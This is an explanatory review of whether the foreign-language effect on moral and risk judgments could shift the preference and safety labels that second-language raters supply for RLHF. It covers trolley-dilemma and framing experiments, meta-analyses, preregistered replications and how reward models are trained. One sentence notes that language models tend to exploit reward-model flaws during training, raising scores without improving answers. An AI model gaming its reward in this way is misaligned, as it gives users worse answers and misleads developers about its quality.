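# Second-Language Raters and the Foreign-Language Effect on Moral and Harm Judgments

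## Rating AI outputs in a second language: the question and its terms

AI companies pay people to compare and label chatbot responses, and use the results to train and test later versions. Much of this work is in English, but many raters grew up speaking another language. Since 2012, psychologists have reported that people answer some moral dilemmas and risk problems differently when they read them in a foreign language, which they call the foreign-language effect. If the effect carries over to rating work, some of what AI systems learn about right and wrong could depend on the language the raters were reading.

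A rater (also called an annotator or labeler) is someone a company pays to compare or label AI outputs. A rater might grow up speaking Swahili but work in English. She reads a user's question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix and has to pick the better of two answers. One lists the combinations, names the gas each gives off and explains what to do after an accident. The other warns that some mixtures are poisonous but withholds the list in case somebody wants to make the gas on purpose. The list is more useful to nearly everyone who would ask, but it is also of some use to the rare person who means harm. Next she may have to decide which of two versions of a joke about an ethnic group is more offensive. She makes these judgments in English, and she might or might not make them differently in Swahili.

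### What happens to the pick

Her pick is used in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect preferences from people and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output raters would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

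*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the record of each choice as a prompt, two responses, and a label on the response the worker judged more helpful or more harmless. The record does not include the worker's first language and contains little information about how strongly the worker felt. Some interfaces let raters grade their preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the grade to a plain choice before training. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an earlier Anthropic project, the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Under that rule, a rater who finds an answer appalling and a rater who finds it somewhat worse than the other answer leave identical records. So if a foreign language merely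 dulls a rater's reaction, the data change only where the dulling flips her choice or makes her preference weak enough to be discarded.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, the score. An algorithm then works through the records and adjusts the model until, as far as possible, the picked answer in each pair scores higher than the other one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians, that only the gap between the two scores matters, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. The first batch of data in the earlier Anthropic project held about 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harm. Developers want reward models because, once trained on such data,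 they can score answers that no person has read.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. Without it, training tends to exploit flaws in the reward model, which raises scores without improving the answers.

Other AI models now supply much of this feedback. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and a judgment by an AI model less than a cent, but also reports that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad outputs) as work the company gets from people through data-work platforms.

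### Safety labels

Raters also do safety annotation, labeling prompts or outputs as harmful, offensive or acceptable, usually one item at a time. For *Pluralis v0.1*, a set of test questions from six Asia-Pacific countries, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had raters decide whether a model's answer encourages or enables material harm, illegal acts or physical danger in the country concerned. Raters chose safe, unsafe or unsure, marked severity on a five-point scale, and consulted written standards when a case was borderline. Three bilingual people rated each answer, and the majority decided the label. Combining ratings this way is common. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in African languages, three native speakers labeled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and they and an expert language coordinator voted on the category of harm.

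Developers use such labels to measure how often a model misbehaves and to build automatic judges. Parrish and colleagues, for example, used human labels as the correct answers when they tuned and checked an AI evaluator, which could then label many more outputs than people could. If the human raters all share a bias, their labels will reflect it, and checking the evaluator against those labels will not reveal it.

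Projects define "harm" differently. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, counts offensive or biased responses as unsafe. Parrish and colleagues put offence on a separate scale of cultural appropriateness. By their rules, advice to give someone a clock is safe but inappropriate in Chinese-speaking settings, where the phrase for giving a clock sounds nearly the same as the phrase for attending a funeral. Language could therefore affect one of these judgments without affecting the other.

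### First, second and foreign languages

A person's first language (L1), or native language, is the one they grew up speaking. A second language (L2) is any language learned after that. Researchers call a second language foreign when the person learned it mainly in class and uses it little in daily life. English is a foreign language for a student in Madrid who has lessons twice a week, but hardly one for a nurse from Manila who has worked in London for twenty years, even though it is a second language for both.

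The foreign-language effect is a difference in judgments or choices caused by presenting the same problem in a foreign language instead of the first language. McFarlane, Cipolletti Perez and Weissglass (2020), in *Thinking in a Non-native Language*, stress that it is not an effect of being bilingual. Everyone in these experiments knows both languages, but one group reads the problem in the first language and the other reads it in the foreign one. Comparing raters in Nairobi with raters in Ohio would not isolate the effect, because the two groups would also differ in upbringing, religion, law and other ways.

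*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) takes the human effect as background and examines the related question of whether a language model reasons differently about ethics when the prompt is in another language. The worry about raters instead concerns the language in which people read before the model learns from their ratings.

### The two trolley problems

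Most of the moral experiments use a pair of imaginary cases. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the participant can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the same five are in danger, but the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but people reading in their first language tend to accept diverting the trolley and not pushing the man.

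Researchers code accepting the sacrifice as a utilitarian choice, meaning that the person accepts a harmful act because it produces the better total outcome. They code refusing as a deontological choice, meaning that the person refuses the act because it breaks a moral rule, regardless of the outcome. Both labels imply a reason that researchers do not observe in the experiment. Someone may agree to the push out of indifference to the man, or may refuse it because the plan sounds unlikely to work. The moral foreign-language effect, which the first experiments reported for the footbridge dilemma, is a rise in choices that researchers code as utilitarian, whatever people's reasons for making them.

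### Odds ratios and intervals

Studies of the effect mostly report their results as odds ratios. In an invented example, 20 of 100 people who read the footbridge dilemma in their first language would push, compared with 30 of 100 who read it in a foreign language. The odds of pushing are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the first group and 30 to 70, or about 0.43, in the second. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio here is larger than the ratio of people who would push, which is 30 to 20, or 1.5.

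With so few people, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the study. Here it runs from about 0.9 to 3.3, which includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 2.1 and would no longer include 1.

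Now suppose that the second interval comes from many studies combined, with an average odds ratio of 1.7. The true effect may still differ between studies because the participants, languages and wording differ. A prediction interval accounts for this variation and gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study is expected to fall. If the true effects vary moderately (a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios), the prediction interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.2, while the confidence interval for the average is still 1.4 to 2.1. The average effect would be well established, but the next group might still show none. The prediction interval is more useful for AI raters because they are a new group, though it assumes that they resemble the groups in the earlier studies.

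### The argument

The case for worrying about second-language raters rests on five premises.

1. People judge moral and risk problems differently in a foreign language. This could turn out to be false in the ordinary way, if larger studies do not find what the early ones found. It could also be true of the footbridge dilemma and of little else.

2. The difference extends to judgments of offence and harm. No company pays raters to decide about trolleys. The rater with the cleaning products compares two texts, and nobody dies on the spot whichever she picks. Even the direction of a shift is hard to guess. More utilitarian judgment might favour the useful list of mixtures, but it gives no obvious verdict on an ethnic joke, where there is hardly any benefit to set against the insult.

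3. AI raters are the kind of people who show it. If the effect depends on having learned the language in class and seldom using it, a rater who went to school in English and works in it all day may not show it.

4. The shift survives guidelines, pooling and training. In the earlier Anthropic project, workers largely relied on their own intuitions about what is harmful, which leaves plenty of room for a shift. A detailed rulebook leaves less, provided that raters follow it, and Lambert counts it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Instructions can also do damage: Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that unclear ones can bias the feedback systematically. As for pooling, a majority vote removes the slips that raters make independently of one another. It does not remove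 a lean that all three raters share. After that the shift still has to be large enough for the reward model to learn it and for the language model's behaviour to change.

5. It makes the learned values worse. RLHF is one form of value learning, which means inferring from human judgments or behavior what an AI system should aim at. The OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its purpose as getting models to do what "a given set of humans" want, and the same humans may want different things in different languages. It does not follow that the first-language judgment is the better one. McFarlane and colleagues discuss thinking in a foreign language as a deliberate aid to better decisions, though they caution that it may impair thinking in some circumstances.

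The conclusion needs all five premises, and each can fail separately. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all five together a chance of about 17%. If only the claim about worse values fails, models will still have learned judgments that the same raters would not have made in their first language, and developers would have to decide which set of judgments they want. If the psychological effect itself turns out to be negligible, some problems with second-language rating remain. For example, a rater who has never come across a particular English slur may label it harmless.

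## The first experiments on moral dilemmas and risk

The claim that people judge some problems differently in a foreign language goes back to two papers, one about risk and one about killing. In *The Foreign-Language Effect*, Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) gave students a choice between a sure result and a gamble. Two years later, Keysar and Hayakawa joined a team led by the Barcelona psychologist Albert Costa in giving students the footbridge and switch dilemmas.

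### The disease problem

The gamble came from the Asian disease problem. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports how students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia answered it. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader has to choose between two programs. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose the sure option. Another 155 students read a version that described the same programs in terms of deaths. In the first program, 400 people die for certain. In the second, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Only 22% of these students chose the sure option, although it leaves 200 people alive in both versions.

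A framing effect is a difference in people's choices caused by how the options are worded, when the outcomes are the same. It troubles decision theorists because a rational person's preference should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions they read (Kühberger, 2023, *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*). The effect is robust. In an earlier analysis of more than 40 studies with problems like this one, Kühberger and colleagues found that 63% of people took the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when it was worded as a loss.

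### Framing in a foreign language

Keysar and colleagues tested whether the gap would change in a foreign language. Their three experiments included 368 students who had learned the foreign language mainly in class and had no parent who spoke it natively. In Chicago and Raleigh, 121 English speakers read about the disease in English or Japanese. In Daejeon, 144 Korean speakers read a version about 600,000 jobs in Korean or English, and in Paris, 103 English speakers read the jobs version in English or French. The researchers randomly assigned each student a language and a wording.

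In English, 77% of the first group chose the sure option when its outcome was described as lives saved and 47% when it was described as lives lost, a gap of 30 points. The test statistics imply a gap of only about three points in Japanese. The other two groups also showed the usual framing effect in their first language. In the foreign language, their gap was slightly reversed, by no more than about three points in Daejeon and eight in Paris.

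Keysar and colleagues wrote that the framing effect "disappears" in a foreign language, but with about 30 people reading each version in each language, no single experiment could establish that. The Japanese result alone is compatible with anything from a gap of about 20 points in the opposite direction to one of nearly 30 in the usual direction. Together, the results from the 191 people who read in a foreign language provide stronger evidence. A rough calculation puts the largest plausible framing effect among them at about 12 points, or half the usual size. Keysar and colleagues also tested directly whether the gap differed between languages, which was necessary because an effect can be statistically significant in one language and not in the other even when the two estimates are close. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one they found less than once in a thousand times.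 So the framing effect clearly shrank in these students, whether or not it vanished. Later results are mixed. Korn, Heekeren and Oganian (2018) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which German speakers showed a framing effect in their foreign language too.

Students who ignored the text and picked at random would also show no framing effect. To check for this, Keysar and colleagues gave 84 English speakers in Chicago the jobs problem in Spanish. The sure option was chosen by 75% of those who read about jobs saved and 71% of those who read about jobs lost, or 21 and 20 people out of 28. A third group of 28 read a version in which the sure option saved only 1,000 jobs and the gamble had a two-in-three chance of saving all of them. Only 14% chose the sure option. The students had evidently read the numbers, although such a bad option is easy to spot even with a partial understanding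 of the text.

A smaller framing effect can have causes other than better reasoning. Polonioli (2018), in *A Blind Spot in Research on Foreign Language Effects*, cites evidence that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Read this way, the two versions describe different outcomes, so it is sensible to respond to them differently. People reading in a foreign language may be more likely to miss what a phrase implies beyond its literal meaning, which would shrink the framing effect. Polonioli offers this as a hypothesis to test. It would matter for rating because much offensive language relies on implication.

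### Bets

Most people turn down an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 because the possible loss matters more to them than the possible gain, a tendency called loss aversion. Keysar and colleagues offered 18 hypothetical bets of this kind to 146 Korean-speaking students, nearly all of whom had also taken part in the framing experiment. They accepted 67% of the bets in English and 57% in Korean, and language made a difference only when the stakes were high. In Chicago, 54 English speakers received $15 in cash and could risk it one dollar at a time on coin tosses that each paid back $2.50 or nothing. They took 71% of the bets in Spanish and 54% in English.

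The second experiment used real money, but it was small and its result only just reached statistical significance. In both experiments, every bet favoured the player on average, so students would have accepted more bets whether they calculated more carefully or worried less about losing. The acceptance rates cannot show which of these happened.

### The footbridge in four language pairs

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, moved from questions about money and medicine to the footbridge dilemma. Their first experiment had 317 participants in four groups, each with a different pair of languages. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to one of the two languages and given a packet with the story and a cartoon of the scene. The table shows how many said they would push the man, and the results of a second experiment.

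| First language and foreign language | People | Would push, first language | Would push, foreign language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Korean, English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| English, Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| English, French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| Spanish or English, Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |
| All four groups | 317 | 20% | 33% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Spanish, English | 397 | 19% | 47% |
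| English, Spanish | 328 | 18% | 40% |
| Both groups | 725 | 18% | 44% |

The overall rise in the first experiment, from 20% to 33%, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2. The Hebrew group showed an unusually large rise, but it had only 18 members, and its percentages fit one person out of ten choosing to push the man in the native language and six out of eight in the foreign one. Costa and colleagues attributed the size of that gap to the small sample and repeated the analysis without the group. The figures became 21% and 31%, an odds ratio of about 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly 1 to about 2.9, so the result is only just statistically significant. The Korean figures also rest on very few people, since nobody would push the man in Korean and three out of 40 would in English. The fact that all four groups moved in the same direction is some reassurance, although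 if language made no difference, all four would rise by chance about one time in sixteen.

The researchers excluded another 72 people, 41 of them because they had not understood the story. Only the foreign-language packet contained a comprehension check, so these 41 presumably came from the foreign-language group, where they would have made up about a fifth of the readers. Excluding them was reasonable because someone who has not understood the dilemma cannot report a judgment about it. But the experiment then compared people who had passed a comprehension check with people who had not taken one, so chance alone no longer determined who was in each group.

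### Crossing Spanish and English

Costa and colleagues considered a cultural explanation for some of these results. Spanish-speaking societies tend to be more collectivist than English-speaking ones, so reading in Spanish might make people think of the common good and be more willing to sacrifice one man for five. The effect would then come from Spanish itself rather than from using a foreign language.

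The second experiment tested this idea with native Spanish speakers who knew English and native English speakers who knew Spanish. Both groups were more willing to push the man when they used their foreign language. Among the English speakers, 40% would push him in Spanish and 18% in English. Among the Spanish speakers, 47% would push him in English and 19% in Spanish. If Spanish itself encouraged the sacrifice, both groups should have been more willing to push him in Spanish. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter from the University of Chicago, describes testing each language as both native and foreign as the field's way of ruling out explanations based on a particular language or its culture. This design does not rule out effects of foreignness in general. For instance, a person who reads the story in any foreign language may picture the bridge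 in another country and the man as a foreigner.

Across both groups, 18% would push in their first language and 44% in the foreign one, an odds ratio of about 3.6. The same people also answered the switch dilemma, where 81% would divert the trolley in their first language and 80% in the foreign one.

The shift on the footbridge was larger among people who knew the foreign language less well. Participants rated their own reading, writing, speaking and listening, and Costa and colleagues divided them into those above and below the average. The less proficient group was 32 percentage points more likely to push than people reading in their first language, and the more proficient group 20 points more likely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it led them to predict that highly proficient speakers would show a much smaller effect. They could not test this with their own sample,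 because participants had spent an average of one to three months in a country where people speak the foreign language, and the researchers had excluded Spanish speakers with more than ten months in one. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, later combined the results of many moral experiments and found that proficiency made no reliable difference.

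### Whole classrooms

The second experiment was more than twice the size of the first, but its design was weaker in one respect, because the researchers assigned languages by classroom rather than by student. Classes had between 10 and 50 students, in subjects ranging from architecture to criminology. Students in the same class tend to resemble each other, so 725 of them provide less information than 725 people assigned individually. The published tests don't adjust for this. Without that adjustment, the odds ratio of 3.6 has a confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.0. If the average class had 25 students and 5% of the variation in answers came from differences between classes, the interval would widen to about 2.2 to 5.9, which is still well above 1.

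A more serious problem would be if the classes that read in a foreign language already differed from the others. Costa and colleagues do not report how they assigned languages to classes. The switch dilemma results are somewhat reassuring, because if the foreign-language classes had generally favoured saving more lives, they should have differed from the others there too, and they did not.

Costa and colleagues also gave 455 of the students a test of three short logic problems. Of those working in the foreign language, 60% solved at least one, compared with 47% of those working in their first language. Costa and colleagues cite this as evidence that the foreign-language readers understood what they read. But according to the Chicago chapter, using a foreign language usually makes no difference to abstract problems. It is therefore quite possible that the foreign-language classes happened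 to have more good reasoners, or that excluding weak readers left a higher proportion of them in the foreign-language group. This would not explain the footbridge result, because even among students who solved none of the three problems, the foreign language raised the share who would push by 27 percentage points.

Comprehension checks were also looser than in the first experiment. The researchers excluded anyone who rated their own understanding of the text below 50%. The remaining participants rated their understanding at about 86% on average, but people who misread a sentence often do not realize it.

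In the first experiment, which assigned people to languages individually, the shift was 13 points, or 10 without the Hebrew group. In the second, it was 26 points. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the cartoon, so assignment by classroom may not explain the larger shift. But the smaller estimate comes from the more reliable design and is closer to later results. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the average effect across later studies as very small and present only in dilemmas like the footbridge, where the person acting has direct contact with the victim.

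### Room to move on the switch

Costa and colleagues expected no change on the switch dilemma, because people find pulling a switch less upsetting than pushing a man. They acknowledged that a ceiling effect might also explain the lack of change, since 81% of people already accepted the sacrifice and few were left to change their minds.

If the foreign language had multiplied the odds of acceptance by 3.6 in the switch dilemma, as it did in the footbridge dilemma, acceptance would have risen from 81% to about 94%. An experiment of this size would have easily detected that increase, so the ceiling effect is not masking an effect as strong as the one on the footbridge, though it could be masking a weaker one. It is also possible that the 19% who refused had firm convictions and would have refused in any language.

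A group that starts further from the ceiling would give a better test. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel and colleagues, 2015) tested such a group in Italy. Of the participants who read the switch dilemma in Italian, 53.8% would pull the switch, compared with 67.7% of those who read it in German or English. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 104 participants the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 33. On the footbridge dilemma, the same study found a clear increase, from 12.8% to 40%.

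Both of these papers on moral judgment therefore base their main result on a single story, the footbridge dilemma. A larger sample makes the estimate for that story more precise, but it cannot show that the effect occurs with other moral problems, because anything peculiar to the story, such as the oddness of stopping a train with a man's body, would affect every participant. *The Moral Foreign-Language Effect* (Cipolletti, McFarlane and Weissglass, 2016) also reported that the effect extends to moral judgment.

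### From choices to conclusions

Costa and colleagues concluded that a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction to the thought of pushing the man, which leaves them freer to weigh harms and benefits. Keysar and colleagues had explained their results on risk in much the same way. Neither team measured emotion in these experiments. Both relied on earlier research that had found weaker reactions to emotional phrases in a foreign language, and Costa and colleagues also cited the contrast between the footbridge and the switch as evidence.

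Participants in the experiments chose between two options. Students who read the footbridge story in a language they had learned after childhood or at school were more likely to say they would push, and those who read about the gamble were less affected by its wording. Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, accepts these findings but disputes that they show better reasoning, since people may agree to push merely because they are less reluctant to harm one person.

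The philosopher Alva Noë went further in WCBE's *Sound Conclusions Can't Emerge From A Conceptual Void*, a 2014 commentary for American public radio. Costa and colleagues had assumed that people can understand a dilemma equally well in two languages while feeling differently about it. Noë replied that feeling is part of understanding, so people who react differently have not understood the same thing. He also denied that ticking a box on a questionnaire is a moral judgment, because a judgment has to respond to reasons and arguments. That may be a fair complaint against a theory of morality, but it is a weaker objection in the case of AI raters, because a ticked box is often all that a developer collects from them.

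## Whether the effect replicates, and how large it is

Other laboratories soon repeated the early experiments with new languages and stories. Some found shifts as large as the 26 points Costa and colleagues reported from their classrooms. Many found no effect, and a few found that people were less willing to sacrifice anyone when they read in the foreign language. By 2022, four teams had combined the results in meta-analyses, which average the findings of many studies and usually give more weight to the more precise ones.

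### Four averages

Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022) pooled 91 experiments from 15 articles, with 13,886 participants, in *Decision-making depends on language*. About four-fifths of the experiments used moral dilemmas, most often the footbridge dilemma, and the rest used decision problems such as the Asian disease problem. The average odds ratio was 1.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 1.6. An odds ratio above 1 means that people reading in the foreign language more often chose the utilitarian option in a dilemma, or the option the researchers classed as unbiased in a decision problem.

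*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covered only moral judgment. Across 19 papers, it found an average Hedges' g of 0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small. Circi and colleagues found a g of 0.22 for moral dilemmas, as reported in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021). The fourth meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), confirmed an effect in personal dilemmas, where the person acting harms someone directly, as in the footbridge dilemma. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) used an odds ratio of 1.64 from that meta-analysis to plan its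 experiments.

A standard formula converts g into an approximate odds ratio, so that the four averages can be compared. The last column of the table shows how each average effect would change the acceptance rate in a group where 20% accept the sacrifice in their first language, about the rate Costa and colleagues found for the footbridge dilemma.

| Meta-analysis | Average effect | Would accept in the foreign language |
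|---|---|---|
| Del Maschio and colleagues, dilemmas and decision problems | odds ratio 1.34 | 25% |
| Circi and colleagues, moral dilemmas | g = 0.22 | 27% |
| Zhu and colleagues, all moral stories | g = 0.23 | 28% |
| Zhu and colleagues, personal dilemmas | g = 0.32 | 31% |
| Zhu and colleagues, impersonal dilemmas | g = 0.11 | 23% |
| Stankovic and colleagues | odds ratio 1.64 | 29% |

All of these are well below the rise from 18% to 44% in the classroom experiment and much closer to the rise from 20% to 33% in Costa and colleagues' first experiment.

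### What an odds ratio of 1.34 amounts to

If 20% of people would push the man in their first language, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.34 gives 0.335, which means about 25% would push him in a foreign language, an increase of about one person in twenty.

The effect varies widely around this average. Del Maschio and colleagues calculated an I² of 72.8%, which means that nearly three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Their prediction interval for the odds ratio in a new study runs from 0.29 to 6.11. From the same 20% baseline, using a foreign language could lower acceptance to about 7% or raise it to about 60%.

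On a logarithmic scale, the interval implies that the true effect would be absent or reversed in about a third of new groups. Del Maschio and colleagues expect the great majority of similar studies to find the effect, because most of the interval lies above 1. But how much of it lies above 1 depends on the scale, and odds ratios are symmetrical only on a logarithmic one, where 0.5 is as far from 1 as 2 is. The researchers also tested whether the variation depended on the age at which people learned the language, their proficiency, the type of problem, whether it was written or spoken, or whether the dilemma was personal or impersonal. None of these made a statistically significant difference, so the analysis gives no way to predict whether a particular group of raters will show the effect.

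An effect of this size is also hard to detect. If each person answers one dilemma, a study needs about 1,050 people in each language to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true figures are 20% and 25%. The median sample in Zhu and colleagues' meta-analysis is about 160 people for both languages together, and the largest is 861. With 80 people in each language, an experiment would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. Any significant result would also overestimate the difference, because at that size only a gap of about 13 percentage points or more reaches significance. Giving each person several dilemmas, as many studies did, adds some power, but a striking result for the footbridge dilemma alone in a small experiment is probably an overestimate.

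### Where the meta-analyses disagree

The early experiments suggested that the effect occurs when people imagine pushing a man but not when they imagine pulling a switch. Zhu and colleagues agree. They found a g of 0.32 for personal dilemmas and concluded that there is no effect for impersonal ones. But their average for impersonal dilemmas is 0.11, with a confidence interval (0.03 to 0.20) that excludes zero. That average is 0.05 in the experiments where people chose between two options and 0.27 in those where they gave a rating on a scale.

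This would matter for safety annotation if it held up, since some projects ask raters to grade severity. But the evidence is thin, because the scale figure is based on eight results, four of which come from a single experiment with 256 people.

Del Maschio and colleagues found no reliable difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas, but their estimate was imprecise. Their analysis had about an even chance of missing a true difference as large as the one Zhu and colleagues found. The balance of evidence favours a larger effect in personal dilemmas, which makes it harder to extend the effect to rating work, where direct physical harm by the reader's own hand rarely comes up. For everyday moral stories, the closest material to a rater's task, Zhu and colleagues report a g of 0.12, with an interval from slightly below zero to 0.28. The effect there could therefore be nil or nearly as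 large as in personal dilemmas.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on how similar the two languages are. According to Nadarevic and colleagues' summary, Circi and colleagues found a g of 0.30 for dissimilar pairs such as English and Spanish, but only 0.06 for similar pairs such as English and German. Zhu and colleagues found no such difference, but they sorted the pairs by language family, which counts English and Spanish as related, so the two teams were not testing the same thing. Nadarevic and colleagues point out that nobody has explained why similarity should affect moral judgment if proficiency does not. They also suspect a confound, because the studies of similar languages may have given each participant more dilemmas.

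Stankovic and colleagues found a smaller effect among people who rated their own reading ability higher, while Circi and colleagues and Del Maschio and colleagues found no reliable relationship between proficiency and the effect.

### How independent the averages are

The four meta-analyses with similar results draw on largely the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. Del Maschio and colleagues searched for articles published between 2012 and May 2020, and nearly all the papers in Zhu and colleagues' list date from the same years. Both teams include, for example, the footbridge results of Costa and colleagues and those of Miozzo and colleagues, who tested speakers of Italian and regional languages such as Venetian.

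A few laboratories also supply much of the data. Three papers by Costa, Keysar and various colleagues account for about half of the people in Zhu and colleagues' list. One of these papers found almost no effect in two experiments on everyday moral stories with 1,375 people, so the team evidently did not publish only its successes. But Zhu and colleagues count one of the strongest positive results twice, by entering the 725 students from Costa and colleagues' classroom experiment once as a single group and once divided by native language.

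An average of published studies will overstate the effect if researchers don't publish studies that find no effect. The usual check is to plot each study's effect against its precision. If small studies that found nothing are missing, the remaining small studies will show larger effects than the big ones, and the plot will be lopsided. Egger's test, which measures this lopsidedness, was not significant in Del Maschio and colleagues' data, and they concluded that there was no evidence of publication bias.

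But Del Maschio and colleagues also report that the least precise studies in their funnel plot had the largest effects, and that no study of medium or low precision showed a null or reversed effect. We would expect this pattern if small studies that failed to find the effect had gone unpublished. Egger's test can easily miss such a bias when few studies are imprecise and the true effects vary as much as they do here. It also can't detect a bias that affects large and small studies alike, such as trying several dilemmas and reporting only those that showed the effect. Del Maschio and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles in English, so they would have missed any unpublished failures to find the effect.

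Zhu and colleagues did include three Chinese master's theses. Two of the theses' nine results are very large, with a g above 1.1, and the other seven lie between −0.29 and 0.20. Small samples would produce about this much scatter, so these results neither confirm nor dispel the suspicion.

### Two preregistered studies in Mannheim

A better safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data. Nadarevic and colleagues preregistered two experiments with German speakers who had learned English. They expected to find the effect and wanted to find its cause.

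In the first experiment, 64 people, nearly all of them psychology students, judged eight dilemmas in a laboratory. Each dilemma came in four versions, as required by a statistical model of moral judgment, so everyone answered 32 questions. The standard versions, in which a harmful act produces the better outcome, can be compared with earlier work. In these versions, people accepted the act 42% of the time in English and 48% of the time in German, a small difference opposite to the prediction. In the footbridge dilemma, one of 28 people (4%) would push the man in English and six of 36 (17%) would in German, so the reversal could easily be chance. The difference was in the predicted direction for only one of the eight dilemmas, which asked whether a police officer should torture a suspected kidnapper to find the missing children.

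The preregistered rules excluded people who had spent more than ten months in an English-speaking country, as Costa and colleagues had done. When the researchers included them, the reversal on the footbridge dilemma became statistically significant, with 3% willing to push the man in English and 17% in German. One such result is not surprising with that many dilemmas and two ways of choosing the sample, and it would be a mistake to conclude that using English makes Germans less willing to push. But if the two percentages had been swapped, the result would have looked like a successful replication.

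The second experiment was online and much larger, with 505 people after exclusions. Each person judged only four dilemmas, all in the same version, and 124 people received the standard version. Acceptance of torture again differed by language, at 72% in English and 54% in German, and the difference was just significant. For the footbridge dilemma, acceptance was 24% in English and 19% in German. Acceptance differed little between the languages on the other two dilemmas, or on all four combined.

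Nadarevic and colleagues concluded that the effect, if it exists, is either quite small or very fragile, and that its real-world importance is highly questionable. The first part seems right, but calling the second experiment a "failure" overstates its evidence against the effect. The footbridge figures give an odds ratio of about 1.35, almost exactly the average that Del Maschio and colleagues found, and all four dilemmas together give about 1.3. The experiment was too small to distinguish such an effect from zero. Nadarevic and colleagues had planned both experiments to detect effects roughly twice as large. Their results do count against a shift as large as the one in the classroom experiment.

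### Same choices, less confidence

Hu and colleagues ran their studies as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the work before anyone knew the results. They recruited Americans online who had grown up speaking only English and were fluent in Spanish. In the first study, 150 people read 24 dilemmas, half of them personal, in either English or Spanish. They gave an immediate answer to each and rated how right it felt on a seven-point scale. Then they reread the dilemma, took as long as they liked, gave a final answer and rated their confidence in it.

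Language had no detectable effect on the choices (odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.70 to 1.38), and there was no sign of a larger effect in the personal dilemmas. The interval excludes the odds ratio of 1.64 that Hu and colleagues had planned the study to detect, but it just includes 1.34.

Other measures did change. People reading in Spanish took about a third longer to give their first answer and averaged nearly 17 seconds reconsidering it, compared with nine in English. They were less confident in their first answers and also in their final ones, where confidence averaged 5.28, against 5.66 in English. They also reversed their decisions more often (odds ratio 2.24). Hu and colleagues think that the extra effort of reading a foreign language makes people feel less certain and so prompts them to reconsider, without necessarily changing their final decision.

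The second study, with 121 people and a different set of dilemmas, replicated only the slowing in Spanish. People took 32 seconds to give a first answer in Spanish, compared with 20 in English. They were no more likely to reverse their decisions in Spanish, and the drop in confidence was too small to be significant. A statistical model that separately estimates concern for rules and concern for outcomes showed no effect of language on either.

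A rater who is slower and less confident but picks the same answer doesn't change the data if a developer records only the answer. The reversals are more concerning because they suggest that a second-language rater might be less consistent. Pooling several raters' answers would remove much of that inconsistency.

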